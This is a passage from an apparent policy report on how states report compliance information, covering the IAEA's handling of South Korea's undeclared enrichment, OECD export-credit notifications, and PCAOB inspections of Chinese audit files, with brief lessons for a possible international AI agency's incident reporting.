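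The IAEA's board considered the case in November 2004. Under the agency's statute, if the board finds a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, it must report the state to the UN Security Council. The board made no such finding and adopted no resolution, but agreed to a conclusion by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada. In the text, published by the IAEA (2004), the board called South Korea's failure to report "of serious concern". It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and welcomed South Korea's cooperation and corrective actions.

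South Korea had worked for this result. Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to council* reported that the country's vice foreign minister had prepared a speech for the board calling its non-proliferation record "exemplary beyond any doubt". Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) claimed that South Korean officials had pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report. The claim is second-hand, and any such attempt failed, since his published report describes the enrichment in detail.

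Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, was the most authoritative critic of the decision. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he argued that South Korea had clearly been in non-compliance because it had used undeclared material in sensitive work over many years and some of its early responses could look like concealment. He called the decision an "unfortunate precedent" and thought it was partly political. South Korea was taking part in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and a referral would have been embarrassing. The board had also not yet made a formal finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse.

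South Korea's alliance with the United States probably helped it, but some of its allies had their own reasons to want the case referred to the Security Council. The State Department played down the experiments, but John Bolton, the American undersecretary for arms control, promised not to apply a double standard. Wolfsthal wrote that Bolton and other hardliners favoured a Security Council resolution on South Korea because it would help them refer Iran.

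Defenders of the board's leniency could also point to real differences between South Korea's case and Iran's. Robert Einhorn, a former American non-proliferation official, told The New York Sun that Iran had violated its obligations for 18 years, on a very large scale and under senior direction (*IAEA to Detail S. Korea's Secret Uranium Project*). Goldschmidt himself accepted that there was no sign of military involvement in South Korea and no basis for concluding that it had a policy of concealment. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), ElBaradei said that South Korea had tightened its controls on nuclear material and introduced special training for its atomic scientists.

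The argument from voluntary correction is only partly convincing. South Korea volunteered the laser enrichment before inspectors could prove it, but it admitted the plutonium work after inspectors had twice found particles, and it declared the chemical enrichment after they asked about it. Even its August declaration omitted some of the conversion work, which emerged only through later inspections. A rule that rewards voluntary disclosure should treat these cases differently, but the board gave South Korea credit for all of them together.

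Goldschmidt's best evidence that the board had another choice was its treatment of Libya. In March 2004 the board found Libya in non-compliance over an actual weapons programme and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only", while praising its cooperation. The Council imposed no penalty and welcomed Libya's decision to abandon the programme. The board could have done something similar with South Korea. That would have embarrassed Seoul and might have made other governments less willing to confess, but it would have recorded the breach without penalising South Korea for admitting it.

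In February 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments over many years, and again the board made no finding. Goldschmidt thought the board had probably taken the South Korean case into account. He also wrote that Iran tried to exploit the inconsistencies between these cases in its own defence.

To prevent a repetition, Goldschmidt proposed that any special report on a country should count as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise. One objection is that the agency's staff might then mention serious breaches in the less detailed annual report instead. Goldschmidt thought this unlikely because the agency would lose its credibility if a hidden breach came out later. His answer is reasonable for an obvious breach, but less so for a borderline one, where staff could honestly choose either route. An AI agency would have the same problem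 if every special report on a powerful member automatically counted as a report of non-compliance.

### The broader conclusion and lighter inspections

*IAEA Confirms Korea Uses Atomic Energy Peacefully* (Na, 2008) reports that the IAEA continued to visit South Korea's nuclear facilities and interview researchers and officials for several more years. In June 2008 the agency announced that it had found no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in the country during 2007. It said it had clarified all the issues about the past experiments, but Goldschmidt pointed out that it had explained how in a report the public could not read.

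For a state with only the older agreement, the IAEA can normally conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use. If the Additional Protocol is also in force and the agency finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. The protocol does not guarantee this result, which the IAEA reached for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force in 2024.

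A state with the broader conclusion can move to "integrated safeguards", which usually involve fewer routine inspections because some declared material needs less frequent checking if the IAEA is confident that the country has no hidden plant to process it. Used reactor fuel, for example, is of little use to a bomb-maker who cannot extract the plutonium. *Research on the IAEA State-Level Safeguards Approach in KAERI* dates the start of integrated safeguards in South Korea to 1 July 2008, less than a month after the IAEA announced its conclusion.

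Lighter inspections are a sensible reward because they also save the IAEA money. They give a government a reason to keep reporting fully, since the agency reviews its conclusion about the country every year and can withhold it. But they probably did not cause South Korea's confession, which came almost four years before the reward. The account by Kang and colleagues suggests that KAERI confessed because it expected inspectors to find the uranium.

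An AI agency could offer something similar, such as fewer audits for countries that report incidents promptly and completely. It would first need a way to look for incidents those countries had not reported. Otherwise it could reduce its checks on the countries that filtered out the most incidents.

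## What governments tell the OECD about export credits

Export credits are state-backed loans and guarantees that help foreign customers buy a country's goods. Governments report their own export credits to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, even when the exporter is a national champion. The OECD has no inspectors to look for undeclared deals, unlike the IAEA, which could send inspectors to look for uranium that South Korea had not declared. But the reports go to competing governments, which have a commercial reason to read them closely and complain about gaps.

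### Why governments limit export credits

Governments support their exporters through export credit agencies. The OECD's *Export credits* explains that these can be state institutions or private companies acting for the state. An agency can lend to the foreign buyer directly, subsidize the interest on a bank's loan, or insure the bank in case the buyer fails to pay.

A low-interest loan can win an export order much as a price cut would. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer sells $100 million of locomotives to a foreign railway, which pays $15 million upfront and borrows the remaining $85 million, repaying the principal in ten equal yearly instalments. Over the ten years, the railway pays about $32.7 million in interest at a 7% rate, or about $23.4 million at 5%. If private banks offer 7% and a state agency offers 5%, the state's loan saves the railway more than $9 million, and a competitor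 with slightly better locomotives may lose the order. Other governments can respond with subsidies of their own, so that several countries use taxpayers' money to compete for the same sale.

Governments agreed the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits to limit this competition. It took effect in April 1978 and now has eleven participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the current text, which the OECD (2026) issued in January, buyers must pay at least 15% of the contract value up front and, in most cases, repay the rest within 15 years. The text also sets minimum interest rates and risk fees that agencies must charge. The rules cover credits with repayment terms of two years or more, except those for military equipment or farm products.

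No court enforces the Arrangement, which the participants regard as a gentlemen's agreement, and any of them can leave with 180 days' notice. However, according to the OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings*, credits that follow the rules have a "safe haven" under the subsidy agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), so other countries have less scope to challenge them at the WTO.

### What a government must report, and when

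Governments report most ordinary deals only after committing to them. They must give advance notice of the more generous ones, such as a loan of more than SDR 10 million with a repayment term of over ten years. (The SDR is a unit of account used by the International Monetary Fund, and SDR 10 million is roughly $14 million.)

If the railway in the example wanted twelve years to repay its $85 million, the agency's government would have to notify all the other participants, and copy the OECD's secretariat, at least ten calendar days before committing to the loan. The others could object to the loan but not veto it. Once the government committed the money, it would file a second report with the reference number of its original notice, which would let the others compare the plan with the deal.

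The other participants can delay deals that involve certain concessions. For example, an agency may want to charge a lower risk fee because a guarantor in a third country has promised to pay if the buyer does not. If any participant asks to discuss this during the ten-day notice period, the government must wait another ten days. It must also tell all participants its final decision.

The rules are stricter for tied aid, which the recipient must spend on goods from the donor country, because governments can use it to disguise export subsidies. A donor must usually give notice 30 working days before bidding closes or before it commits the money, whichever comes first. If the other participants do not give the project substantial support, a donor that still wants to proceed must write to the OECD's secretary-general and explain which overriding national interest, unrelated to trade, forces it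 to do so. An AI agency could borrow this rule by letting governments cut passages from incident reports only if an official signs a letter giving the reason.

Participants can also question each other:

| Situation | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| One participant asks another what terms it would support | Reply within seven calendar days | The participant that asked, any others it asked, and the secretariat |
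| One participant asks another for a face-to-face consultation | Agree within ten working days | The participants and countries outside the Arrangement |
| One participant has good reason to think another's offer breaks the limits | The suspected government clarifies within two working days | The participants, through the secretariat |
| Any participant wants a meeting about the suspect offer | The secretariat organizes it within five working days | The participants |

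If a participant has received a loan application and wants to know what a competitor might offer, it must first give the most favourable terms it would itself support. The competitor must then provide as much information as it can, including its best indication of its likely decision, and correct its answer if anything changes. This is a fairly demanding exchange for rivals, and it probably helps that they must keep it confidential and expect to ask each other similar questions in the future.

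Under the procedure for suspect offers, the state-backed terms cannot take effect until the special meeting has reached an outcome, and a foreign buyer may choose another supplier in the meantime. Delay helped the home state in the earlier example of the freight company, but here an exporter may lose the order if its government is slow to explain its loan.

The participants also anticipated that a government might filter what it reports by splitting one contract into several and notifying them separately, or by leaving out a part that depends on the others. The participants can still treat the pieces as a single package when they judge whether a loan contains aid, though this only works if somebody discovers the missing part.

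Participants can also consent by staying silent. A participant can propose a "common line", an agreed set of terms for a particular deal or type of deal. If nobody has rejected it after 20 days, the secretariat leaves it open for another eight days, then treats any participant that has still not rejected it as having accepted it.

### Matching a competitor's offer

A participant that discovers another government's generous offer can match it for its own exporter. This removes much of the advantage of making the offer, since the first government still has to pay for the subsidy but its exporter may no longer win the order.

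A government that wants to match a competitor's terms must first make every reasonable effort to verify that those terms have official support. It must then notify the other participants as if it had proposed the terms itself. If the notice period would run past the deadline for bids, it must announce its intention to match as early as it can. Participants can also match terms offered by governments outside the Arrangement, under the same notification procedures.

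Governments can also learn about competing offers through buyers. A railway with two offers can show one manufacturer the other's terms, and that manufacturer will probably tell its own export credit agency. But the railway may exaggerate to get a better deal, so verification matters.

No comparable buyer exists for an AI incident report. The freight company would not collect competing accounts of the break-in, and it might prefer to keep quiet. Export credits are also easier to compare, because a loan can be summarized in a few figures, such as the interest rate and the number of years. An incident report can omit the most important event even if every sentence in it is accurate.

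### What changed in 2023

In July 2023 the participants loosened the financial limits and asked for more information about how agencies used the new limits. The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026) puts the earlier maximum repayment term at 8.5 years for buyers in high-income OECD countries and 10 years elsewhere. The revision raised it to 15 years for most goods and 22 years for nuclear plants and many climate projects. It also lowered the minimum risk fee on some long loans to riskier borrowers and allowed more flexible repayment schedules.

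In return, the revision introduced the advance notice for loans of more than ten years. Governments must now also report the actual repayment schedule of every loan afterwards, including the largest instalment and the share repaid by the halfway point. If the schedule does not match the borrower's expected cash flow, they must justify it in detail. This should make it harder to hide a subsidy in the timing of the payments, which would not show up in a report of only the interest rate and the final repayment date.

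The secretariat must study these schedules every two years. If more than 30% of the loans in the study use the special flexibilities, the participants have to review the rules. This is a sensible use of reports, because a share that large would suggest that the exception had become normal, which a single loan could not show. The threshold also gives governments that like the exception a small reason to describe their loans as standard.

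Bell (2023), in *Landmark modernisation for OECD Arrangement on export credits*, called the changes a complete game changer for the industry. Most of the bankers and officials he quoted welcomed the longer loans, which they had lobbied for, and none dwelt on the reporting. But not every recent change required more information. In October 2017 the participants dropped several notification duties and set a minimum of SDR 2 million for advance notices, a fifth of the threshold that now applies to long loans.

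### Loans that Germany and Canada did not notify

The reporting duties apply only to "official support" by or on behalf of a government. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two state-owned lenders, Germany's KfW and Canada's EDC (now Export Development Canada), did part of their export business outside that definition. Both lent to foreign buyers through what trade officials called "market windows". They treated this lending as ordinary commercial business, so their governments did not report the loans.

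KfW also had a government-supported window that lent at the Arrangement's minimum interest rates. Two KfW loans for similar machines could therefore fall under different reporting rules, depending on which window the bank used.

American officials objected that they could not tell whether market-window loans were really commercial. A state-owned lender can often borrow more cheaply than a private bank, so it could profit from a loan that no private competitor could afford to offer. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (Ex-Im Bank) stressed that it had no market window and that all its medium- and long-term loans followed the Arrangement. It found that Canada and Germany were the only G7 members to offer market-window support, and it attributed the growth of Canada's export lending to EDC's market window.

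The defence was that these lenders assessed risks and set prices as a commercial bank would. A private bank financing the same sale would not have to show its customers' terms to foreign governments, so it seemed unfair to require this of KfW or EDC just because the state owned them. This argument has some merit. Today KfW IPEX-Bank's *Supporting the export industry with a fair approach* describes a lender that often works alongside other financial institutions, and if private banks join a loan on the same terms, those terms are probably close to the market's. But the bank also presents its work as support for German and European exporters, and such support is what the Arrangement is supposed to regulate.

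Neither side could settle the matter without the loan documents. A government had to notify a loan if it was official support, which depended partly on the loan's terms. Only the lender and the borrower knew those terms, so the lender could avoid disclosing them by claiming that the loan was not official support, and nobody else could check.

A dispute between Brazil and Canada over regional jets shows how this could work. Brazil complained to the WTO that Canada was subsidizing sales by Bombardier, its national champion in aircraft. The WTO panel asked Canada for details of EDC's financing for one American airline, and Canada refused, saying the procedures did not adequately protect confidential business information. The panel found no subsidy in that transaction. On appeal in 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body let the finding stand, but it held that Canada had a duty to answer and that a panel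 could draw an unfavourable conclusion from a refusal. It added that it might well have drawn such a conclusion itself.

Canada's refusal therefore worked in that transaction, but Brazil brought another case, and in 2002 a panel found that some other EDC financing had been a prohibited subsidy. According to the OECD, the aircraft disputes led the participants to clarify and strengthen the Arrangement in 2003. At the end of that year, KfW announced that it would move most of its export lending into a separate, wholly owned subsidiary. If the subsidiary had to borrow on commercial terms, that would answer part of the complaint about cheap funding, but foreign governments would still not see the loans.

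Participants have since also looked at untied aid loans, which recipients can spend on goods from any country. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)254* (2025) concerned a plan to bring a separate agreement on the transparency of these loans into the Arrangement. Governments can evidently extend reporting to loans that they do not regard as normal export credits.

A home state could use similar reasoning to leave AI incidents out of its reports. It might classify a break-in by an unreleased model as private research, and so not an incident it had promised to declare. If the only evidence for this came from the developer, the agency would be in much the same position as the Americans who asked about KfW.

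### The American answer to a lender that would not talk

Congress responded in June 2002. *Market windows* (2002), section 635i-9 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, calls on the United States to seek more transparency about market windows. If the information shows that they put American exporters at a disadvantage, the United States should seek common rules and disclosure requirements within the Arrangement.

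The same law allows Ex-Im Bank to break the Arrangement's limits to match a market window if matching would help the negotiations, or if the available information confirms that the foreign loan is more generous than private lenders would offer. The bank can also do so if the foreign lender refuses to provide enough information for it to decide. This last provision gives foreign lenders less reason to keep their terms secret, since they may face a subsidized American competitor anyway.

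A lender whose terms were truly commercial would have some reason to disclose them, because this would remove one of the grounds for matching. But the Americans could still match the loan to put pressure on the lender's government in the negotiations.

The law also has a practical weakness, because nobody can accurately match unknown terms. Ex-Im Bank understood that it could act even without enough information to match the financing exactly. Suppose KfW had secretly offered a loan at 6% and Ex-Im Bank, guessing, offered 5%. American taxpayers would be subsidizing an exporter to match a rate that nobody had offered, and Germany would have a fair complaint of its own.

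In a report from about 2003, Ex-Im Bank wrote that it had not yet used the power. It is unclear whether it did so later. An unused power can still be useful as a threat, and the bank said this one was meant to advance negotiations and put American exporters on an equal footing. The United States already used matching this way for tied aid. Ex-Im Bank did not offer tied aid first, but it worked with the Treasury to decide whether matching a foreign offer would create leverage for new rules or help enforce existing ones.

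The threat seems to have done little to get information. The Arrangement had an article on market windows in 1997, but the 2026 text has none. KfW and EDC may have become more open in other ways, or private lending may have made the dispute less important. But Congress had wanted an article on disclosure in the Arrangement, and the United States did not get a lasting one.

This method would also be harder to use for AI incidents. An export credit agency can respond to a secret loan by offering one of its own, but a government can hardly respond to a secret break-in the same way. It would have to do something different, such as restrict access to its market, and show that this was a reasonable response to missing information.

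### China outside the Arrangement

China does not participate in the Arrangement, although its state banks and export insurer support a great deal of trade. Its government has no duty to give the participants advance notice of a loan or to answer their questions within seven days.

The participants have left some room for cooperation with outsiders. The OECD regularly invites non-members to observe its meetings on export credits. Participants have also agreed to share information about their notifications with outsiders, and if an outsider is competing for the same sale, they must answer its questions as they would answer another participant's. They only have to answer if the outsider does the same for them, so China could learn the specific terms they were offering if it was willing to share its own.

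The United States and China launched talks in 2012 on broader rules that would also cover the large emerging economies. The talks stalled, and in 2020 the participants in the Arrangement called for them to be suspended. China had not helped write the OECD rules and had little reason to adopt them as they stood, particularly if they required it to disclose terms that helped its exporters win contracts.

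Matching gives the participants a partial remedy. In 2011 Ex-Im Bank offered to match Chinese financing so that Pakistan could buy locomotives from General Electric. The offer protected an American exporter in one competition but did not give the other participants regular information about Chinese lending.

China's absence also affects how countries in the Arrangement behave. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels research institute, found that agencies outside the EU were increasingly using kinds of finance unavailable to EU agencies, partly because of competition from countries that the Arrangement did not bind. In an online comment that Bell quoted, an adviser at the Dutch export credit agency wrote that the more generous terms of 2023 could help restore fair competition with those countries. If an AI agency lacked one of the leading AI powers, its members could face similar pressure and might tolerate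 less reporting from their own developers because a foreign competitor was reporting nothing.

The published OECD totals are also incomplete, because they exclude loans by countries outside the Arrangement and loans that participants make outside its rules. A researcher who relied on them would miss all Chinese lending and could mistake a move into market windows for a fall in government support.

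### Reports within the European Union

The EU counts as one participant, but its member states own or direct the export credit agencies, so information can also be lost between the member states and the EU. Under Regulation 1233/2011, which applies the Arrangement within the EU, each member state sends the European Commission an annual report on its agency's activities, including how the agency takes environmental risks into account. The Commission uses these reports to write an annual review for the European Parliament and must evaluate whether the agencies comply with the EU's objectives and obligations.

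The Commission must therefore judge the agencies largely from what their own governments tell it. Campaigners complained that its reviews were inadequate, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the reviews in case 212/2016. In 2018 the Ombudsman recommended that the Commission work with member states and others to improve the template for national reports. She also wanted more analysis and evaluation in the reviews. The Commission responded positively, and she closed the case that year.

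A better template is a reasonable remedy if governments omit information because nobody asked for it. It also makes reports easier to compare, so one country's blank answer stands out. But the Commission would still need another source, such as the agency's loan files or complaints from people near a project, to check whether a completed answer is true.

In 2025, Bruegel still found little transparency about the operations of European export credit agencies, and very limited direction from the EU. If the Commission has difficulty getting a full picture from member states that accept EU law and the EU's court, an AI agency would probably have more difficulty with governments that accept neither.

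Some governments have offered to disclose more than their partners. TXF's *OECD partners to raise energy sector export finance transparency* (2025) reported in November that the EU, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had committed to greater transparency about their export credits for energy. The other six of the eleven participants, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, New Zealand and Türkiye, were not among them. The EU counts as one participant, so the commitment covers many more than five countries.

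The pledge begins with the words "We intend to be transparent", which is weaker than a duty to report by a certain date. Its supporters take a risk, since competitors that disclose nothing may study the supporters' deals. Even so, the five participants can establish a format and show whether disclosure makes their exporters lose business. If it does not, the other six will have a weaker reason to refuse.

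### Airbus and its agents

Governments can also make disclosure a condition of the loan. An exporter that applies to UK Export Finance, Britain's export credit agency, has to answer questions about the agents who helped it win the contract. A company can use an agent's commission to bribe a foreign official. The OECD has a separate recommendation on bribery and export credits.

In early 2016 Airbus told UK Export Finance that some of the company's past applications contained misstatements and omissions about its agents. Airbus had found them while reviewing its own compliance procedures. It also told the French and German export credit agencies, which supported its sales jointly with UK Export Finance. All three suspended new support for Airbus aircraft that spring.

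Britain's Serious Fraud Office opened a criminal investigation a few months later, and French prosecutors began their own in 2017. In 2018 the export credit agencies agreed to consider applications from Airbus again, case by case. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to settle with the French, British and American authorities. Under the British settlement, prosecutors suspended charges that Airbus had failed to prevent bribery in five countries, as long as the company kept to its terms. The English court approved a 50% discount on the British penalty, partly because Airbus had cooperated extensively.

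Airbus gave UK Export Finance inaccurate information in its original applications, even though the agency's support was tied to disclosure, and the agency did not discover the problem itself. But because the agency had asked about agents, Airbus had made false statements to a government whose support it wanted for future sales. It therefore could not treat the missing information as a private matter once its own staff had found it.

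The suspension is striking because Airbus is a national champion, and the French and German governments both owned shares in it. They could have tried to protect the company by continuing to support its sales while they investigated, but this would have been awkward after Britain had stopped. Airbus depended on three agencies for the same kind of support, so no single government could easily have kept the matter to itself.

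The suspension also did less harm than it might have in another year. Private finance for aircraft was plentiful, and only a small share of Airbus deliveries relied on export credits. Boeing, its main competitor, could not take full advantage because from 2015 to 2019 the Ex-Im Bank had too few board members to approve large loans. Governments might have been less firm if the suspension had threatened a large part of Airbus's sales.

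Airbus made its disclosure to national agencies and prosecutors, so the case is evidence of what a company will tell governments. It doesn't show what governments will tell an international body. An AI developer would have a similar reason to correct a false report only if its home state was prepared to suspend something the developer wanted from it.

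## Chinese audit files and American inspectors

Airbus corrected false statements it had made to governments whose support it wanted again. The United States had similar leverage in a dispute over audits, because foreign companies wanted access to American investors. Chinese authorities eventually opened files they had withheld for more than a decade. The inspectors worked for a national regulator rather than an international agency, but much as in most treaty designs, private firms held the records and their home state decided whether foreigners could read them.

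### What the inspectors wanted to read

A company that sells shares in New York must publish accounts and hire an auditor to check them. The auditor's work papers record what its staff examined and how they reached their opinion. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the auditors, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* explains. PCAOB inspectors read the work papers from a sample of audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, uses the same papers to investigate fraud.

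The SEC's *In the Matter of BDO China Dahua CPA Co., Ltd* (2014), a ruling by one of the commission's judges, describes a Chinese seafood company that paid $27 million for another business. That business's main asset was the know-how for an algae-based drink, and the know-how had cost $8,600 five months earlier. The SEC wanted to see how the auditor had tested the value, but the auditor said Chinese law barred it from giving papers to a foreign government.

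The Congressional Research Service dates the tightest restrictions to 2009, when the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) limited American access to audit files on grounds of national security. Auditors who sent papers abroad without permission risked criminal penalties. State secrets were a very broad category, which a partner at Deloitte's Chinese firm understood to cover anything whose disclosure would "affect the interest of the state". The South China Morning Post's *US-China deal on audit inspections runs into snags* reports that a separate objection, over sovereignty, held up an agreement on inspections.

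Every publicly traded company publishes its auditor's report, so the PCAOB could list the audits it had been unable to inspect. An AI agency would have no similar list of incidents to show which reports were missing.

Both sides had also foreseen the conflict. When the Chinese firms of Deloitte and PwC applied to register with the PCAOB in 2004, they enclosed a legal opinion that Chinese law prevented them from complying with the PCAOB's demands for documents. The PCAOB registered them anyway and told them to obey American law.

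### Nineteen boxes

In June 2010 the SEC asked the CSRC for the audit papers on a solar-panel maker it was investigating for fraud. The CSRC requested them from the auditor, Deloitte, which delivered nineteen boxes on 23 July. The CSRC did not pass them on, and it gave the SEC what Judge Cameron Elliot called a "variety" of explanations. Three years later the SEC still did not have the papers.

Unlike in the South Korean case, outsiders could establish who had withheld the information, because Deloitte told the SEC in March 2011 that it had already given the boxes to the CSRC. The firm thus gave the SEC a second way to learn where the papers had gone, though it did not supply the papers themselves.

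In 2012 the CSRC asked Deloitte to search the papers for state secrets. A team spent about two weeks reading every page and listed between 15 and 60 items, including technical know-how and unpublished government policy. CSRC officials accepted most of the list, and Deloitte blacked out the passages with a marker at the CSRC's office. The CSRC then offered the papers to the SEC on two conditions, which the SEC rejected in May as "inconsistent with the assistance" it needed.

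These cuts may have been fairly harmless. The Deloitte partner in charge testified that bank statements, customer confirmations and the auditor's own findings did not generally contain state secrets. These are the papers a fraud investigator would probably want most. But the SEC had to take the word of an auditor whose work it might want to question.

A procedure that the CSRC announced in June 2013 had the same weakness. The audit firm had to redact its own papers, hire a Chinese lawyer to certify that it had followed the procedure, and ask its client to certify that the firm's work was proper. The client could be the company that the SEC suspected of fraud. Chinese officials had told Deloitte to remove only state secrets, not passages that made the firm look bad, but the SEC could not check whether firms did so.

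| Audit papers | What happened | Position at the hearing in July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar-panel maker | The CSRC received nineteen boxes in July 2010 and kept them | The CSRC was still preparing to release the papers |
| Longtop, a software company | Deloitte spent about 9,000 working hours on screening | The CSRC had released the papers, according to Deloitte |
| Printing-equipment maker | The SEC asked the CSRC in June 2011, without success | Deloitte had just given the papers to the CSRC |
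| Seafood company | The finance ministry told the auditor not to send the papers | The SEC had nothing and had not asked the CSRC |

The SEC never asked the CSRC for audit papers in some other cases besides the seafood one. It had given up on some requests because earlier ones had failed. KPMG's Chinese firm learned only in June 2013 that the SEC had not sought its papers through the CSRC. A government that refuses often enough may receive fewer requests, so a count of its refusals would make it look more cooperative than it is.

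The public cannot fully judge who was at fault, because Elliot, the American judge, also withheld information. Before publishing his ruling, he removed large parts of his account of the dealings between the SEC and the CSRC. He said some passages were more candid than was customary among diplomats and might disturb the talks.

In an initial decision, open to appeal, Elliot found that the firms had willfully broken American law and barred four of them from practising before the SEC for six months. Witnesses for the firms insisted that the firms had no choice. One of them, the former SEC commissioner Paul Atkins, added that any replacement auditor would face the same Chinese prohibition. He had a point, since the penalized firms had already asked the CSRC to change its position and failed.

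### The memorandum of 2013

The two governments had been signing agreements since 1994, when the SEC and the CSRC adopted a non-binding memorandum that let either side refuse a request on public interest grounds. Mondaq's *PCAOB Announces Agreement With China On Production Of Audit Work Papers* describes another agreement, announced in October 2012, that was supposed to let PCAOB staff visit China as observers. They still could not carry out inspections there.

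In May 2013 the PCAOB, the CSRC and the finance ministry signed a memorandum on enforcement. It let the PCAOB request papers for an investigation of a particular firm but gave it no right to routine inspections. The PCAOB could share documents with the SEC only if it had obtained them through its own enforcement action, according to China Daily's *China, US agree to share audit details* (2013). The CSRC could still refuse to release papers containing "sensitive information" and would decide case by case what that meant, as Mondaq's *Implementation of the MOU Entered into Between US PCAOB and Chinese Regulators* explains.

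The deal did not work. The PCAOB (2013) later added a note to its announcement, saying that Chinese cooperation had "not been sufficient" to give the board timely access to documents and testimony.

*PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the PCAOB as saying that other countries had legal requirements similar to China's, and that it had reached workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. A home state can evidently see the papers first and still allow real inspections, provided that it finishes its review and hands them over.

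### How the Act of 2020 counts the years

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020, moved the penalty from the auditors to the companies that hired them. It works in three steps:

1. The PCAOB decides whether the position of a foreign authority prevents it from inspecting or investigating audit firms there "completely".
2. The SEC identifies every listed company that used one of those firms for its annual accounts. The U.S. Congress' *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* calls a year in which this happens a "non-inspection year".
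3. After three non-inspection years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the company's shares on American markets.

Suppose a Chinese retailer with an auditor in Shanghai files its accounts each April. If the PCAOB found in December 2021 that it did not have proper access to auditors in Shanghai, the SEC would identify the retailer after its filings in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and the ban would follow in 2024. If the PCAOB gained access before the third filing, the count would restart. The SEC would not have to prove that anything was wrong with the retailer's accounts, or even that the retailer had any control over its auditor's files.

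The PCAOB made its first finding of blocked access on 16 December 2021, covering both mainland China and Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB (2021), 15 firms there had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion. The SEC began naming companies in March 2022. It had named more than 160 by late August, according to TechNode (2022).

### The agreement of August 2022

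On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a new agreement. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the deal lists three main terms, each of which addressed an earlier problem. The PCAOB alone would choose the firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete work papers, without redactions, and could keep information they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone who had worked on the audits.

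The governments did not publish the agreement (Davis Polk, *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*), so outsiders have to rely on official summaries, which differ in emphasis. The CSRC told CGTN (2022) that the deal rested on a "principle of equivalence", under which each side could inspect firms in the other's territory. Zou (2022) reported that it included procedures for personal and other sensitive data. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation* (2022) added that inspectors could view certain "restricted data" only in private. Private viewing, like the nuclear rule on sensitive drawings, is a much smaller restriction than redaction because inspectors still see the information, but it may limit what they can later use as evidence.

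The inspections would also take place in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. This was probably easier for Beijing to accept, although the South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

### What the first inspections found

The PCAOB treated the first inspections as a test of the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks between September and November 2022. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC in Hong Kong, and neither firm knew it had been selected until after the agreement was signed.

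According to a second PCAOB *FACT SHEET* (2022), published in December, the inspectors deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had closed to them, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They began with five audits, then added one from each firm in which that firm had assisted another auditor, and an eighth after one of the firms disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. The PCAOB said that Chinese authorities had not withheld or redacted anything, had met both deadlines for transferring documents, and had produced every witness. On 15 December it withdrew its finding that access was blocked.

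This was a demanding test, but the PCAOB was judging an agreement it had negotiated, and a finding of failure would have brought many companies closer to a trading ban. Eight audits at two firms also could not show how China would treat the rest. The SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, was suitably careful in a statement carried by CCH (2022), saying that the Chinese authorities had complied "at least in 2022".

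The PCAOB published its inspection reports in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG Huazhen audits it reviewed and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. Such a deficiency means the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. It does not mean the company's accounts were false, although the auditor may have to do more work or tell the company to change them. Compliance Week's *PCAOB finds ‘unacceptable’ deficiency rates in first China/Hong Kong inspections* reported that the problems at KPMG included its work on companies' revenue.

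Seven out of eight is a poor result, but the inspectors picked risky and complex audits, so it doesn't show how often Chinese audits fail overall. The PCAOB had also said in December that the problems were similar in type and number to those in other first inspections around the world. Still, the results suggest that secrecy had protected some weak auditing, whether or not Beijing intended it to.

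Access continued after the first year. The two firms accounted for 40% of the market share of US-listed companies with auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong, and CPA Practice Advisor (2023) reported that the PCAOB expected its inspections to cover 99% by the end of 2023. In December 2025 the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no findings in effect against any country, so no company entered 2026 under threat of a ban. The PCAOB must reconsider at least once a year whether any country is blocking its inspections. The absence of a finding is weaker evidence of access than a published test like the one in 2022, because small delays or disputes over particular files might not lead to a finding.

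Individual firms can still refuse to cooperate. FindKnowDo's *PCAOB Sanctions Chinese Accounting Firm for Reporting Violations* describes a Chinese firm that lost its registration partly because it had not answered a demand for documents. The PCAOB treated this as the firm's own failure rather than obstruction by Beijing.

### Whether the threat opened the files

The PCAOB credits the Act for its access, and the timing supports this. Talks had failed for more than a decade. The SEC began naming companies in March 2022, and in April the CSRC started helping with the PCAOB's requests for documents, four months before the agreement. CSRC officials also told TechNode that Chinese companies could avoid delisting if the cooperation satisfied both sides.

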